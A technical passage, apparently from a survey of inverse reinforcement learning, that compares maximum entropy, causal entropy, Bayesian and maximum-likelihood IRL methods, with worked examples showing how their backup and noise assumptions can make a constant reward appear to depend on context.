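The Pittsburgh model is deterministic, since a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. With random transitions, a trajectory depends on luck as well as on choices. Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing every chance outcome in advance, which makes the task deterministic, and then averaging over the draws. This average is intractable, so they assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every draw. The resulting approximation multiplies each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities:

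P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) × ∏ T(s′ | s, a)

The 2008 form wrongly lets a high reward make up for a low probability, as if the demonstrator could choose the outcome of random events. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or take a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state worth −100. They note that the 2008 form favours the shortcut if the discount factor is low enough.

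With a discount factor of 0.2, for example, the safe path has total reward 0.2 and weight exp(0.2) = 1.22. The lucky shortcut has weight ½ exp(1) = 1.36, and the unlucky one has a weight of practically zero. The model therefore gives the lucky shortcut a probability of 53%, the safe path 47% and the unlucky shortcut almost nothing. No agent could produce these probabilities, because half of all shortcuts are unlucky. The expected reward of the shortcut is −49.5.

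This error distorts the inferred reward. Changing the penalty from −100 to −10 or −1,000 would barely change the three probabilities. If the features measure only the two outcomes, an analyst who fits the model to a cautious demonstrator cannot explain the caution with a severe penalty. The analyst can make the shortcut unlikely only by lowering the value of the goal.

### The causal entropy model

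Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey repaired the model in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent learns the result of a random transition only after acting, so future states cannot influence earlier choices. The causal entropy model therefore keeps the transition probabilities fixed and maximises only the randomness of the choices,

H = E[−Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

subject to the same constraint on the features. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is this causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total would therefore favour actions with unpredictable results.

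Solving the new problem with multipliers gives

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The last two lines are the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal policy with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The two values are close when one action is clearly best. For example, Q-values of 5 and 0 give V = 5.01. Two actions worth 5 each give V = 5.69, and the extra ln 2 is the entropy of an even choice between them.

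Without discounting, the 2008 form is the same apart from its treatment of the next state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + ln Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

The non-causal maximum-entropy model averages the exponentials of the values, so the best outcome has the most influence on the result. The causal model averages the values themselves. For the shortcut, the non-causal calculation gives 0.31 and the causal one gives −49.5. Under the causal model, the agent takes the shortcut less than once in 10²¹ attempts.

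When each action has only one possible next state, the two formulas are identical, V(s) is the logarithm of Z(s), and the models agree without discounting. Discounting makes later choices more random in the trajectory-level model, because it shrinks the reward differences behind them, but it does not have this effect in the causal policy.

The learning loop also stays the same. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation, the forward pass applies the resulting policy with the true transition probabilities, and the update adds the gap between observed and expected features.

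In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator expects to keep making random choices, unlike the demonstrator in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model. Cao and colleagues' ambiguity result applies to the causal model, so maximising causal entropy does not make an unrestricted reward identifiable.

Ziebart and colleagues proved that the causal model has the smallest worst-case log loss, a measure of prediction error, among all models that use only the information available at each choice. The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the true feature expectations. They tested the model on a pursuit game with three agents on a 4×4 grid, where each agent's moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. With five training trajectories per setting, it predicted the agents' actions consistently better than the older approach across six settings. The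 result is more convincing because neither model generated the data, since the agents followed optimal policies for randomly chosen planning horizons.

Small samples remain a problem for feature matching because the observed averages partly reflect the demonstrator's luck. An agent that takes the shortcut once and succeeds has a perfect record, which a policy that takes the shortcut cannot match on average because half its attempts would fail. To address this, Ziebart and colleagues suggested in 2008 fitting the model once, running the resulting policy in the MDP and using its averages to improve the estimates.

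### A new derivation and exact inference

The 2008 form remained in use, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye returned to it in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2020 and revised in 2021. They replaced the approximate argument for random transitions with an exact one. Let q(τ) be the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities along a trajectory. The 2008 distribution is the one that minimises the relative entropy

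Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ) / q(τ)]

among all distributions that match the features. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, q(τ) is 1 for every possible trajectory, so this is the same as maximising entropy.

The problem arises because the relative entropy in the derivation penalises departures from the transition probabilities but does not forbid them. The 2008 model can therefore give favourable transitions more than their true probability when this helps to match the features. The causal model rules this out by optimising only over policies.

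The same derivation connects the method to relative-entropy IRL, which includes a baseline policy in q(τ). If all trajectories have the same length, the 2008 model is the special case with a uniformly random baseline. This suggests a way to fit that model from sampled trajectories when the transition probabilities are unknown, though Snoswell and colleagues warn that the estimator may favour short demonstrations.

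They also found that the published algorithm does not compute the expected features of its own model, and the original authors confirmed this. Its backward pass treats favorable random transitions as something the agent can choose, but its forward pass uses the true transition probabilities. As a counterexample, they take an MDP in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published algorithm predicts equal visits to all states whatever the rewards, although under the 2008 distribution states with higher rewards should receive more visits.

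With two states worth 0 and 1, the exact model predicts that the agent spends 73% of its time in the better one. But the actions have no effect, so no policy could achieve this, and any real demonstrator would spend half the time in each state. Fitting the exact model to such a record would assign the two states equal value, even though the behaviour contains no information about the reward. The causal model would correctly have a zero gradient for every reward. Exact inference removes an inconsistency in the algorithm without making the model realistic, although it did improve reward learning in Snoswell and colleagues' experiments.

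Snoswell and colleagues' algorithm computes exact visit probabilities by combining, for each state and time step, a sum over all the ways to arrive there with a sum over all the ways to continue. It also works with discounting, rewards that depend on actions or next states, and demonstrations of different lengths. Handling different lengths directly takes time proportional to the square of the longest demonstration's length. To make the time proportional to the length itself, they pad the shorter demonstrations to the same length with an artificial state that has no reward and that the agent can enter at any time but never leave.

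If trajectories can have different lengths, the model also predicts their length. When every state has two actions and there are no rewards, each additional step doubles the number of trajectories, so about half the probability goes to trajectories of the maximum length. The algorithm sets this maximum to the length of the longest demonstration, so one unusually long demonstration can change the inferred reward.

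### Deep and adversarial descendants

Later researchers wanted to avoid hand-chosen features and repeated planning. Deep maximum-entropy IRL replaced the linear reward with a neural network, trained on the difference between observed and expected visits. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification does not apply to a nonlinear reward, though the method seems to work well in practice.

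Guided cost learning (2016) extended the approach to continuous control. It estimates the expected features by sampling trajectories from a separate policy and weighting each by exp(R(τ)) divided by its probability under that policy. A few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update keep the sampling policy close to the one the reward implies.

Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from those of a learned policy, while training the policy to make its actions harder to distinguish. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) works this way, but its reward signal depends on the transitions seen in training. Adversarial IRL (AIRL, 2018) splits the classifier's output into a reward and a term that absorbs expected future value. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after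 training. The GAIL policy failed completely, but training on the AIRL reward produced a new crawling gait.

AIRL's guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state. Guided cost learning also uses the trajectory-level model, which is sound only when transitions are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. If the network can produce only positive rewards, the agent learns to prolong the episode, which is enough to solve some benchmark tasks regardless of what the demonstrations contain. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on fixed-length episodes.

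By 2025, much of the work on these methods aimed to make training more stable. Chen, Zou and colleagues argue in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) that adversarial training is unstable and sensitive to its settings because the reward and policy are trained against each other. They show that several non-adversarial alternatives maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's behaviour, explicitly or implicitly. One of these, IQ-Learn, learns only Q-values and derives the reward from them, which is efficient but makes the reward less reliable when the transitions change. Chen and colleagues' own method limits each change to the reward so that the likelihood never falls. This guarantee assumes that the policy is solved exactly at every step, which the practical version only approximates. In their experiments on simulated robots and recorded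 animal behaviour, the method matched or beat the existing methods.

The original framework is still in use. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches sampled feature expectations to infer what payment fraudsters are trying to achieve. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) multiplies transition probabilities by exponentiated rewards. Recent descriptions of the 2008 model differ on when it applies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) restricts its exponential form to deterministic environments, while *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the 2008 framework handles random ones. Because the label "maximum entropy" covers both forms of the next-state term, an analyst reading a study with random transitions should check which one it used.

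## Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum likelihood can be used to fit more than one model of the demonstrator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses it to find the weights in maximum-entropy IRL, and the MAP estimate in Bayesian IRL is usually a maximum-likelihood estimate if the prior is uniform. Both approaches count as maximum-likelihood IRL in the broad sense.

In the narrow sense, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning means MLIRL, an algorithm that Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011). MLIRL uses the action-level model and assumes that the demonstrator expects to keep making mistakes. In *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Vroman credits Stuart Russell with sketching the general idea in 1998. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement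 Learning* (2012), Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin study a version from 2009 that uses optimal Q-values, as Ramachandran and Amir do.

### The MLIRL algorithm

The analyst supplies an MDP without its reward, a set of features and the demonstrations. Each demonstration i also has a trajectory weight mᵢ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Choose random reward weights w.
2. Compute the Q-values by value iteration. In each round, set Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and then V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), where π(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)).
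3. Take the action probabilities π from the last round.
4. Compute the log-likelihood L = Σ mᵢ Σ ln π(a | s), where the inner sum runs over the state-action pairs in demonstration i.
5. Move w a small step along the gradient of L and return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of updates.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set β to 0.5 and ran 100 rounds of value iteration per update. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 100 steps away have almost no effect on the Q-values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its weight, so stopping after 100 rounds changes the Q-values.

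Step 2 replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a Boltzmann average, which weights each Q-value by the probability of its action. If two actions are worth 5 and 0, a demonstrator with β = 0.5 picks the better one 92% of the time, and the state is worth 4.62 instead of 5. The average is differentiable everywhere, unlike the maximum, and gradient ascent requires this.

For one recorded choice, the gradient is

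∂ ln π(a | s) / ∂w = β [∂Q(s, a)/∂w − Σ π(b | s) ∂Q(s, b)/∂w]

In Ratia and colleagues' version, the derivative of a Q-value with respect to a feature's weight is the expected discounted total of that feature after the action. The update therefore raises a feature's weight if the recorded action leads to more of that feature than the model's average choice does. In MLIRL, the derivative also includes the effect of the new weights on later choices, so Vroman updates the derivatives alongside the values in every round of value iteration.

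The trajectory weights usually count repetitions. Storing the driver's ten school-hours choices as one fast trajectory with weight 1 and one slow trajectory with weight 9 gives the same log-likelihood as listing all ten. Weights can also be fractions, which the extension to hidden contexts uses when it is unclear which context produced a trajectory.

As in the driver example, the estimated reward depends on β. Multiplying β by any positive number and dividing all the reward weights by the same number leaves every action probability unchanged, so the predicted behaviour does not depend on β.

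### One path past the puddles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate MLIRL with a 5×5 grid that contains a start, a goal and some puddles. The data is a single path that takes a shortest route to the goal and misses every puddle. The three features are ground, puddle and goal. The fitted reward is highest at the goal and lower for puddles than for ground. The path has a probability of 0.1662 under this reward.

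The 0.1662 is the probability of the path given the reward, not a 17% chance that the reward is correct. It is high for a whole path. If the path took eight moves, the shortest distance between opposite corners, the average probability per move would be about 80%. Choosing at random among four directions would produce a particular eight-move path once in 65,536 attempts on average. Vroman later reported the same 0.1662 with β = 0.75, which is plausible because changing β does not affect the highest likelihood that the weights can reach.

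The path is also consistent with a demonstrator who ignores puddles and happened to take a dry route. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, but the path is more likely if the demonstrator avoided the puddles on purpose. How much more likely depends on how easy the puddles are to avoid by chance. Suppose an indifferent demonstrator would stay dry on a quarter of trips and a puddle-avoider on all of them. The dry path is then four times as likely under avoidance. An analyst who began with even odds should now be 80% confident that the demonstrator avoids puddles, and one who began at 10% should be only 31% confident. Ten independent dry paths would be about a million times as likely under avoidance.

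So the path is some evidence of a dislike of puddles, but it does not establish the fitted reward. A maximum-likelihood estimate is a point estimate, so it does not show whether the evidence favours it by a factor of four or a million. The risk of reading too much into the path grows with the number of features. If the grid also had 20 irrelevant tile colours, each with a one-in-four chance of being absent from the path, about five would be absent by luck, and the fit would tend to penalise them too. A single path also comes from a single context, and someone who avoids puddles in office shoes may walk through them in boots.

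### When the demonstrator never errs

As noted in the Bayesian section, maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for a driver who chose slow all ten times during school hours. With β = 1, the gradient of the log-likelihood in the reward difference d is −10 P(fast). This is negative for every finite d, so gradient ascent keeps lowering d without converging. Larger problems also have no finite estimate whenever some reward makes every recorded action strictly better than its alternatives, because repeatedly doubling that reward eventually makes the recorded actions more probable.

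In practice, software always returns a number. The table shows the driver's estimate under several common safeguards, using gradient ascent from d = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

| Safeguard | No fast choices in 10 | One fast choice in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −∞ | −2.2 |
| Stop after 10 steps | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Stop after 100 steps | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| Stop after 1,000 steps | −6.9 | −2.2 |
| Non-negative weights for fast and slow that sum to 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
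| Penalty of d²/2 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

With a step limit, the estimate in the first column mostly reflects how long the program ran. It falls by 2.3 with each tenfold increase in the number of steps, while the estimate for one fast choice soon settles. Vroman tried several iteration counts in a grid experiment and kept the one with the best results. If "best" means the highest true reward, an analyst who does not know the true reward cannot choose the iteration count this way.

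The norm bound in the table comes from Ratia and colleagues. Under it, the two records give the same estimate, because both reach the limit, where the model predicts 27% fast choices. A higher β would separate the estimates, so β is no longer just a choice of units under a norm bound. The penalty in the table is equivalent to the standard normal prior from the Bayesian section. It is the easiest of the three safeguards to defend, because the analyst has to state its strength.

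This matters little to someone who only wants a policy, because every estimate in the table favours driving slowly, but it matters a great deal when comparing contexts. An analyst who ran 1,000 steps might conclude that the driver's preference for going slowly in school hours (−6.9) is five times as strong as the preference for speed at night (1.39), when the ratio comes from the step limit. Splitting the data by context leaves fewer choices in each record, so more records show only one kind of choice. A driver who goes fast 10% of the time has a 35% chance of showing no fast choices in ten, but only a 12% chance in twenty.

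### Local optima

The log-likelihood for the driver has a single peak because no choice affects the future. In longer tasks, gradient ascent may stop at a local peak that depends on the random starting weights.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show when the log-likelihood is concave for the causal entropy model. With β = 1, the log-probability of a choice is Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) includes the expected value of the next state, and the log-probability of the next choice subtracts the value of the state actually reached. If transitions are deterministic, these two terms cancel along the whole trajectory and leave a concave function, so every local maximum is global. If transitions are random, the expected value also includes states that the demonstrator never reached, so the cancellation is incomplete. They construct an MDP in which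 concavity fails.

Feature matching remains concave in both cases, but it fits the random outcomes of the demonstrator's actions as well as the choices, while the likelihood depends only on the choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for linear rewards with bounded and identifiable weights, the squared error of feature matching falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. They expect maximum likelihood to be more accurate when transitions are random, but it is unclear whether an efficient algorithm for computing it exists.

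Even the guarantee for the deterministic case does not hold for MLIRL. It relies on a cancellation that works because the causal model's V(s) is exactly the term that normalises the action probabilities. MLIRL's V(s) is a Boltzmann average, which is not that term, so the cancellation fails. A sensible precaution is to run MLIRL from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

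### Does the Boltzmann average converge?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether value iteration with the Boltzmann average converges if it runs indefinitely, and Vroman still called the question open in 2014. Value iteration with the ordinary maximum always converges, because if two sets of Q-values differ by at most 1, their maxima also differ by at most 1, and discounting then shrinks the difference in every round.

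The Boltzmann average lacks this property. With β = 0.5, changing two Q-values from 5 and 0 to 6 and −1 raises the average from 4.62 to 5.79. Each Q-value changes by 1, but the average changes by 1.17, and a discount factor of 0.9 only reduces that to 1.06. The average can also fall when an action improves. Raising the worse action's Q-value from 0 to 1 lowers the value of the state from 4.62 to 4.52, because the demonstrator now chooses that action more often.

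Asadi and Littman largely settled the question in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with an MDP of two states and two actions in which the equations have two solutions for some values of β. They also tested 200 random MDPs. Value iteration failed to finish within 1,000 rounds in eight of them, and three had more than one solution. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) adds that equations of this kind always have at least one solution, which is unique if the agent can never return to an earlier state or if β is small enough.

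When there are two solutions, the same reward can have two likelihoods, depending on where value iteration starts. MLIRL runs a fixed number of rounds, so it always gives a definite answer, but that answer may not be close to any solution. Setting β to 0.5 does not by itself prevent these problems, because large reward weights have the same effect as a large β, and the weights grow when the demonstrator never errs.

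One remedy is to let β increase without limit during value iteration. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves that the values then converge to the optimal ones. But this changes the model, because the demonstrator now plans as if every later choice will be perfect.

Asadi and Littman propose replacing the average with an operator they call mellowmax:

V(s) = (1/ω) ln [(1/k) Σ exp(ω Q(s, a))]

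Here k is the number of actions and ω plays the role of β. Mellowmax never magnifies differences between value estimates, so value iteration has a unique solution. Improving an action also never lowers the value of the state. In the example above, with ω = 0.5, raising the worse action's value from 0 to 1 raises the state's value from 3.77 to 3.87. Asadi and Littman name MLIRL among the methods that might benefit from mellowmax. If every state has the same number of actions, mellowmax differs only by a constant from the backup in the causal entropy model, so adopting it would bring MLIRL much closer to that model.

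### Later maximum-likelihood methods

Many later methods use the causal entropy model's backup, which avoids the convergence problem. They still have to solve an MDP for each candidate reward, which is slow in large tasks. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) instead alternates between one improvement to the policy and one update to the reward. The reward update compares one demonstration with one trajectory simulated from the current policy, and its steps are small so that the policy can adjust to the changing reward.

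After K rounds, the average squared gradient of the likelihood is at most on the order of 1/√K, so reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. For a neural-network reward, this guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point of zero gradient, which may be a local peak. For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove that the objective is concave and that its solution is also the maximum causal entropy solution. This is consistent with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's counterexample because Zeng and colleagues define the likelihood as an expectation over all the demonstrator's possible trajectories, which averages out random variation. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) studies when the same approach reaches a global optimum with very large reward models.

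Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward transfers to the simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs. A policy trained on their reward scored 188, compared with 130 for AIRL's reward and 320 for the true reward. Unlike MLIRL's likelihood, theirs discounts later choices, so a context that appears only late in an episode has less influence on the fit.

The algorithm needs a simulator or access to the real task, and Zeng and colleagues left learning from recorded data alone to future work. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case in two stages. The first fits the demonstrator's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, without using a reward. The second reconstructs a reward from the logarithms of the fitted probabilities, using the recorded transitions to approximate expected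 future values. The paper's error bound separates the error in the policy from the errors in the reconstruction.

The penalty matters because the reconstruction uses the logarithm of P(fast), which is undefined if the driver never goes fast and an unpenalised fit gives P(fast) = 0. Many rewards are compatible with the fitted policy, so Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to select one. They describe it as a representative of the compatible rewards, so the error bound applies to the distance from this representative, not from the demonstrator's true reward.

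## Which assumptions make the three methods disagree

The three methods disagree because their standard versions make different assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses. When some of these assumptions are wrong, a constant reward can look as if it depends on context. The methods are not mutually exclusive, because "Bayesian" refers to the use of a prior, "maximum entropy" to a way of deriving a model of the demonstrator, and "maximum likelihood" to a criterion for fitting one. An analyst can derive a model by maximising entropy, fit it by maximum likelihood and report the same result as a MAP estimate under a uniform prior.

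### Where the methods coincide

In their 2011 paper, Choi and Kim proved that maximum-entropy IRL is a form of MAP estimation. They wrote the likelihood in a general form,

P(D | R) ∝ exp(β f(D, R))

where f scores how well the reward R fits the demonstrations D. Several earlier algorithms then correspond to a choice of f and a prior. For maximum-entropy IRL, f is the log-probability of the demonstrations under the 2008 model and the prior is uniform. For one of Ng and Russell's algorithms, f is the demonstrator's estimated total reward minus the best achievable total, again with a uniform prior.

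The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because almost any objective can be exponentiated and called a likelihood. The algorithms still return different rewards because their scores differ. The theorem is useful mainly because it separates the prior from the model of the demonstrator. Choi and Kim used this separation to combine the maximum-entropy likelihood with a Gaussian prior. On one of their grid problems, this combination recovered the weights as accurately as the Bayesian likelihood with the same prior, and both likelihoods were several times less accurate with a uniform prior. The true weights had been drawn from that Gaussian, which an analyst would rarely know. Even so, an advantage that a study credits to Bayesian IRL may come entirely from the prior.

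A closer equivalence links the causal entropy model to the logit model of choice in economics. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe a person who takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a bonus that the person sees but the analyst cannot. If the bonuses are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), with β equal to 1. The expected value of the best action, including its bonus, is ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). These are the equations of the causal entropy model, although this derivation does not use entropy.

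The two approaches also fit the reward in the same way. Under the logit model with a linear reward, the expected log-likelihood has the same gradient as causal entropy IRL, so it too peaks where the features match. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) had already used this gradient to show that causal entropy IRL is equivalent to the nested fixed point algorithm, which Rust developed for economic data in the 1980s. They place two other economic estimators, which need less computation, in the same family. One computes future values from the observed choice frequencies instead of solving the MDP again for every candidate reward, and the other repeats that calculation with improved estimates.

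The equivalence holds in expectation but can fail in a small sample with random transitions. It also does not cover MLIRL. Rawat and Rust credit Babeş-Vroman and colleagues with making the maximum-likelihood interpretation explicit, but MLIRL uses a Boltzmann average to compute the value of future states, so it maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations under a different model of the demonstrator.

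### Five differences

The table compares the standard version of each method, with separate columns for the two maximum-entropy models.

| | Bayesian IRL (2007) | MLIRL (2011) | Causal entropy (2010) | Maximum entropy (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of choice | Action | Action | Action | Whole trajectory |
| Backup | Max | Boltzmann average | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, over chance outcomes as well |
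| Prior | Chosen by the analyst | None | None | None |
| Output | Posterior over rewards | Single reward | Single reward | Single reward |
| β | Fixed, or given a prior | Fixed | Set to 1 and absorbed into the weights | Set to 1 and absorbed into the weights |

An analyst can mix these settings, for example by putting a prior on the rewards of the causal entropy model and sampling from the posterior. Readers can therefore learn only one or two of a study's assumptions from the name of its method and have to look for the rest.

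The output affects what the analyst learns about uncertainty, but not how the modelled demonstrator behaves under a given reward. Of the settings in the table, only the prior helps to choose between rewards that differ just by a state-dependent potential, the function v(s) of the opening section. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model rather than from any estimator.

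The backup is the rule for computing the value of reaching a later state from the values of the actions available there. The max suits a demonstrator who plans as if the later choice will be perfect, and the Boltzmann average suits one who expects to make mistakes. Log-sum-exp suits one who expects to benefit from having a choice, such as a driver who will hear the traffic news before the next junction.

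### Three equally good routes

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, each with a total reward of 0, and β is 1. Two of the routes share a road as far as a junction, while the third, the lone route, is separate from the start. The driver first chooses between the lone route and the shared road. The table shows the value of reaching the junction under each backup and the predicted share of trips on the lone route, with two variations for comparison.

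| Routes beyond the junction | Max | Boltzmann average | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, worth 0 | 0, 50% | 0, 50% | 0, 50% |
| Two, worth 0 each | 0, 50% | 0, 50% | 0.69, 33% |
| Two, worth 0 and −1 | 0, 50% | −0.27, 57% | 0.31, 42% |

With two equal routes beyond the junction, the max and the Boltzmann average predict shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Log-sum-exp adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the value of the junction because there are two ways to continue, which gives each route a share of 1/3. In the last row, adding a poor route does not change the max, lowers the average because the driver may take it by mistake, and raises log-sum-exp.

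Ziebart and colleagues used an example like this in 2008 to argue against action-level models. In these models, routes compete only with their immediate alternatives and not with routes that branched off earlier, an effect called label bias.

Suppose drivers do split equally among the three routes, and an analyst fits their choices with the max or the Boltzmann average. The lone route gets one trip for every two on the shared road, so the analyst infers a value difference of ln(1/2) = −0.69 against the lone route. If roadworks then close one of the two routes that use the shared road, the same drivers divide evenly between the remaining routes, and the inferred difference disappears. An analyst who recorded the roadworks as a context would conclude that the closure had changed the drivers' preferences.

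The journey home can produce the same illusion. If all three routes leave the workplace by separate roads, the driver chooses among them in a single step, and every backup gives each route a probability of one third. The analyst would then infer that the driver dislikes the lone route in the morning but not in the evening.

An analyst who uses log-sum-exp can make the opposite mistake just as easily. If drivers choose turn by turn and take the lone route half the time, the analyst infers that it is better than each of the others by ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.69. This bonus also disappears when one of the other routes closes, so the analyst can find a context effect that is not there.

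Ziebart and colleagues have some evidence for the trajectory-level model, which predicted held-out taxi routes somewhat better than an action-level one. But its predictions depend on what the analyst counts as a separate route. If the two routes beyond the junction are really two lanes of one road, listing them separately cuts the predicted share of the lone route from a half to a third. In the economists' version, the hidden bonuses for the two lanes would not be independent, because a traffic jam would slow both. Log-sum-exp makes more sense than the other backups when the routes are real alternatives, and less sense when they are near duplicates.

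The error grows with the number of routes. With ten equal routes beyond the junction, the spurious penalty is ln 10 = 2.30. The penalty is also inversely proportional to β, so at β = 10 the original penalty of 0.69 falls to 0.07 and matters less compared with any real difference between the routes.

A closure can also help the analyst find the error. An analyst who carried the penalty of 0.69 over to the roadworks period would predict that the lone route gets a third of the trips, but it actually gets half. Predicting behaviour in a context left out of the fit therefore tests the backup as well as the reward.

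### A risky shortcut on ice

The 2008 model gives too much weight to lucky outcomes, as an earlier example showed, and this can also make a constant reward seem to depend on context. Suppose a driver can take the main road or a shortcut. The main road always gives a reward of 0. The shortcut also gives 0 on a dry day, but on ice it gives +2 or −2 with equal probability, depending on whether the car skids.

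The shortcut's expected reward is 0 on both days, so an action-level demonstrator takes it half the time. The causal entropy model predicts the same. The 2008 model instead adds up the weights of the possible trajectories. On ice, the shortcut has a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76, against 1 for the main road, so its predicted share is 3.76/4.76 = 79%.

Suppose an analyst knows the payoffs and uses the 2008 model to estimate an extra penalty for taking the shortcut in each context. On the dry day the estimate is zero. On ice, the model can match the observed 50% only if the penalty lowers the shortcut's weight from 3.76 to 1, so the estimate is ln 3.76, or about 1.3. The analyst reports that the driver especially dislikes the shortcut in icy weather, although the driver cares only about the expected payoff.

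This spurious dislike grows with the stakes. If the shortcut's reward is +5 or −5, the model predicts that the driver will take it 99% of the time, and the estimated dislike rises to 4.31. With rewards of +0.5 or −0.5, the estimate is only 0.12. Comparing several contexts this way could produce what looks like a consistent aversion to risk.

Estimating the payoffs as well does not help. The driver takes the main road on half of the trips, skids on the shortcut on a quarter, and takes the shortcut without skidding on the other quarter. The 2008 model reproduces these frequencies exactly when skidding and not skidding are both worth 0, so the analyst would conclude that the driver does not mind skidding. With an action-level model, the analyst would conclude only that the two payoffs average to the value of the main road, which is all that can be inferred from the choices.

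The causal entropy model agrees with the 2008 model about the three routes and with the action-level models about the ice. An analyst who finds a context effect should refit the data with another model from the table. If the effect disappears and the contexts differ in the number of routes or the amount of luck, the backup is a more likely explanation than the demonstrator's preferences.

### Weaker preference or more noise

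Suppose a driver keeps to the speed limit in 90% of recorded choices on a familiar road and 73% on an unfamiliar one, and that the choices do not affect the future. With β = 1 on both roads, the reward for keeping to the limit is ln(90/10) = 2.20 on the familiar road and ln(73/27) = 0.99 on the unfamiliar one, so the driver's preference appears to have fallen by more than half. But a driver with a constant preference of 2.20 would keep to the limit at the same rates if β fell from 1 to 0.45 because the unfamiliar road caused more mistakes.

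More recordings of the same choice cannot separate the two explanations, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this for the causal entropy model, where a demonstrator with half the assumed β looks the same as one with half the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in competitive games and warns that assuming the wrong temperature (the inverse of β) biases the scale of the inferred rewards.

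*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes classic trajectory-level models of human demonstrations, in which a single β captures how rationally the person pursues the reward. If an analyst uses the same β in every context, any change in how noisily the person acts shows up as a change in the estimated reward. If each context has its own β, the model can mistake a real change in preference for a change in β. A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate both reward and β, but the priors determine how much of a change in behavior it attributes to each.

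A second kind of choice can help distinguish more noise from a weaker preference, but only if its reward is the same in both contexts. Suppose the driver dislikes paying a small toll equally on both roads and avoids it 75% of the time on the familiar one. If only the noise differs, the log-odds of avoiding the toll should shrink by the same factor as the log-odds of keeping to the limit, so the driver should avoid it about 62% of the time on the unfamiliar road. If only the preference for keeping to the limit has weakened, the figure should stay at 75%.

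### How wrong can the model be?

No demonstrator follows any of these models exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which departures are harmless. They considered an analyst with unlimited data who fits one model to a demonstrator who follows another, and checked whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

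| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Action-level, with the max backup | Any in which every action has some probability and the best actions have the most | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong β only |

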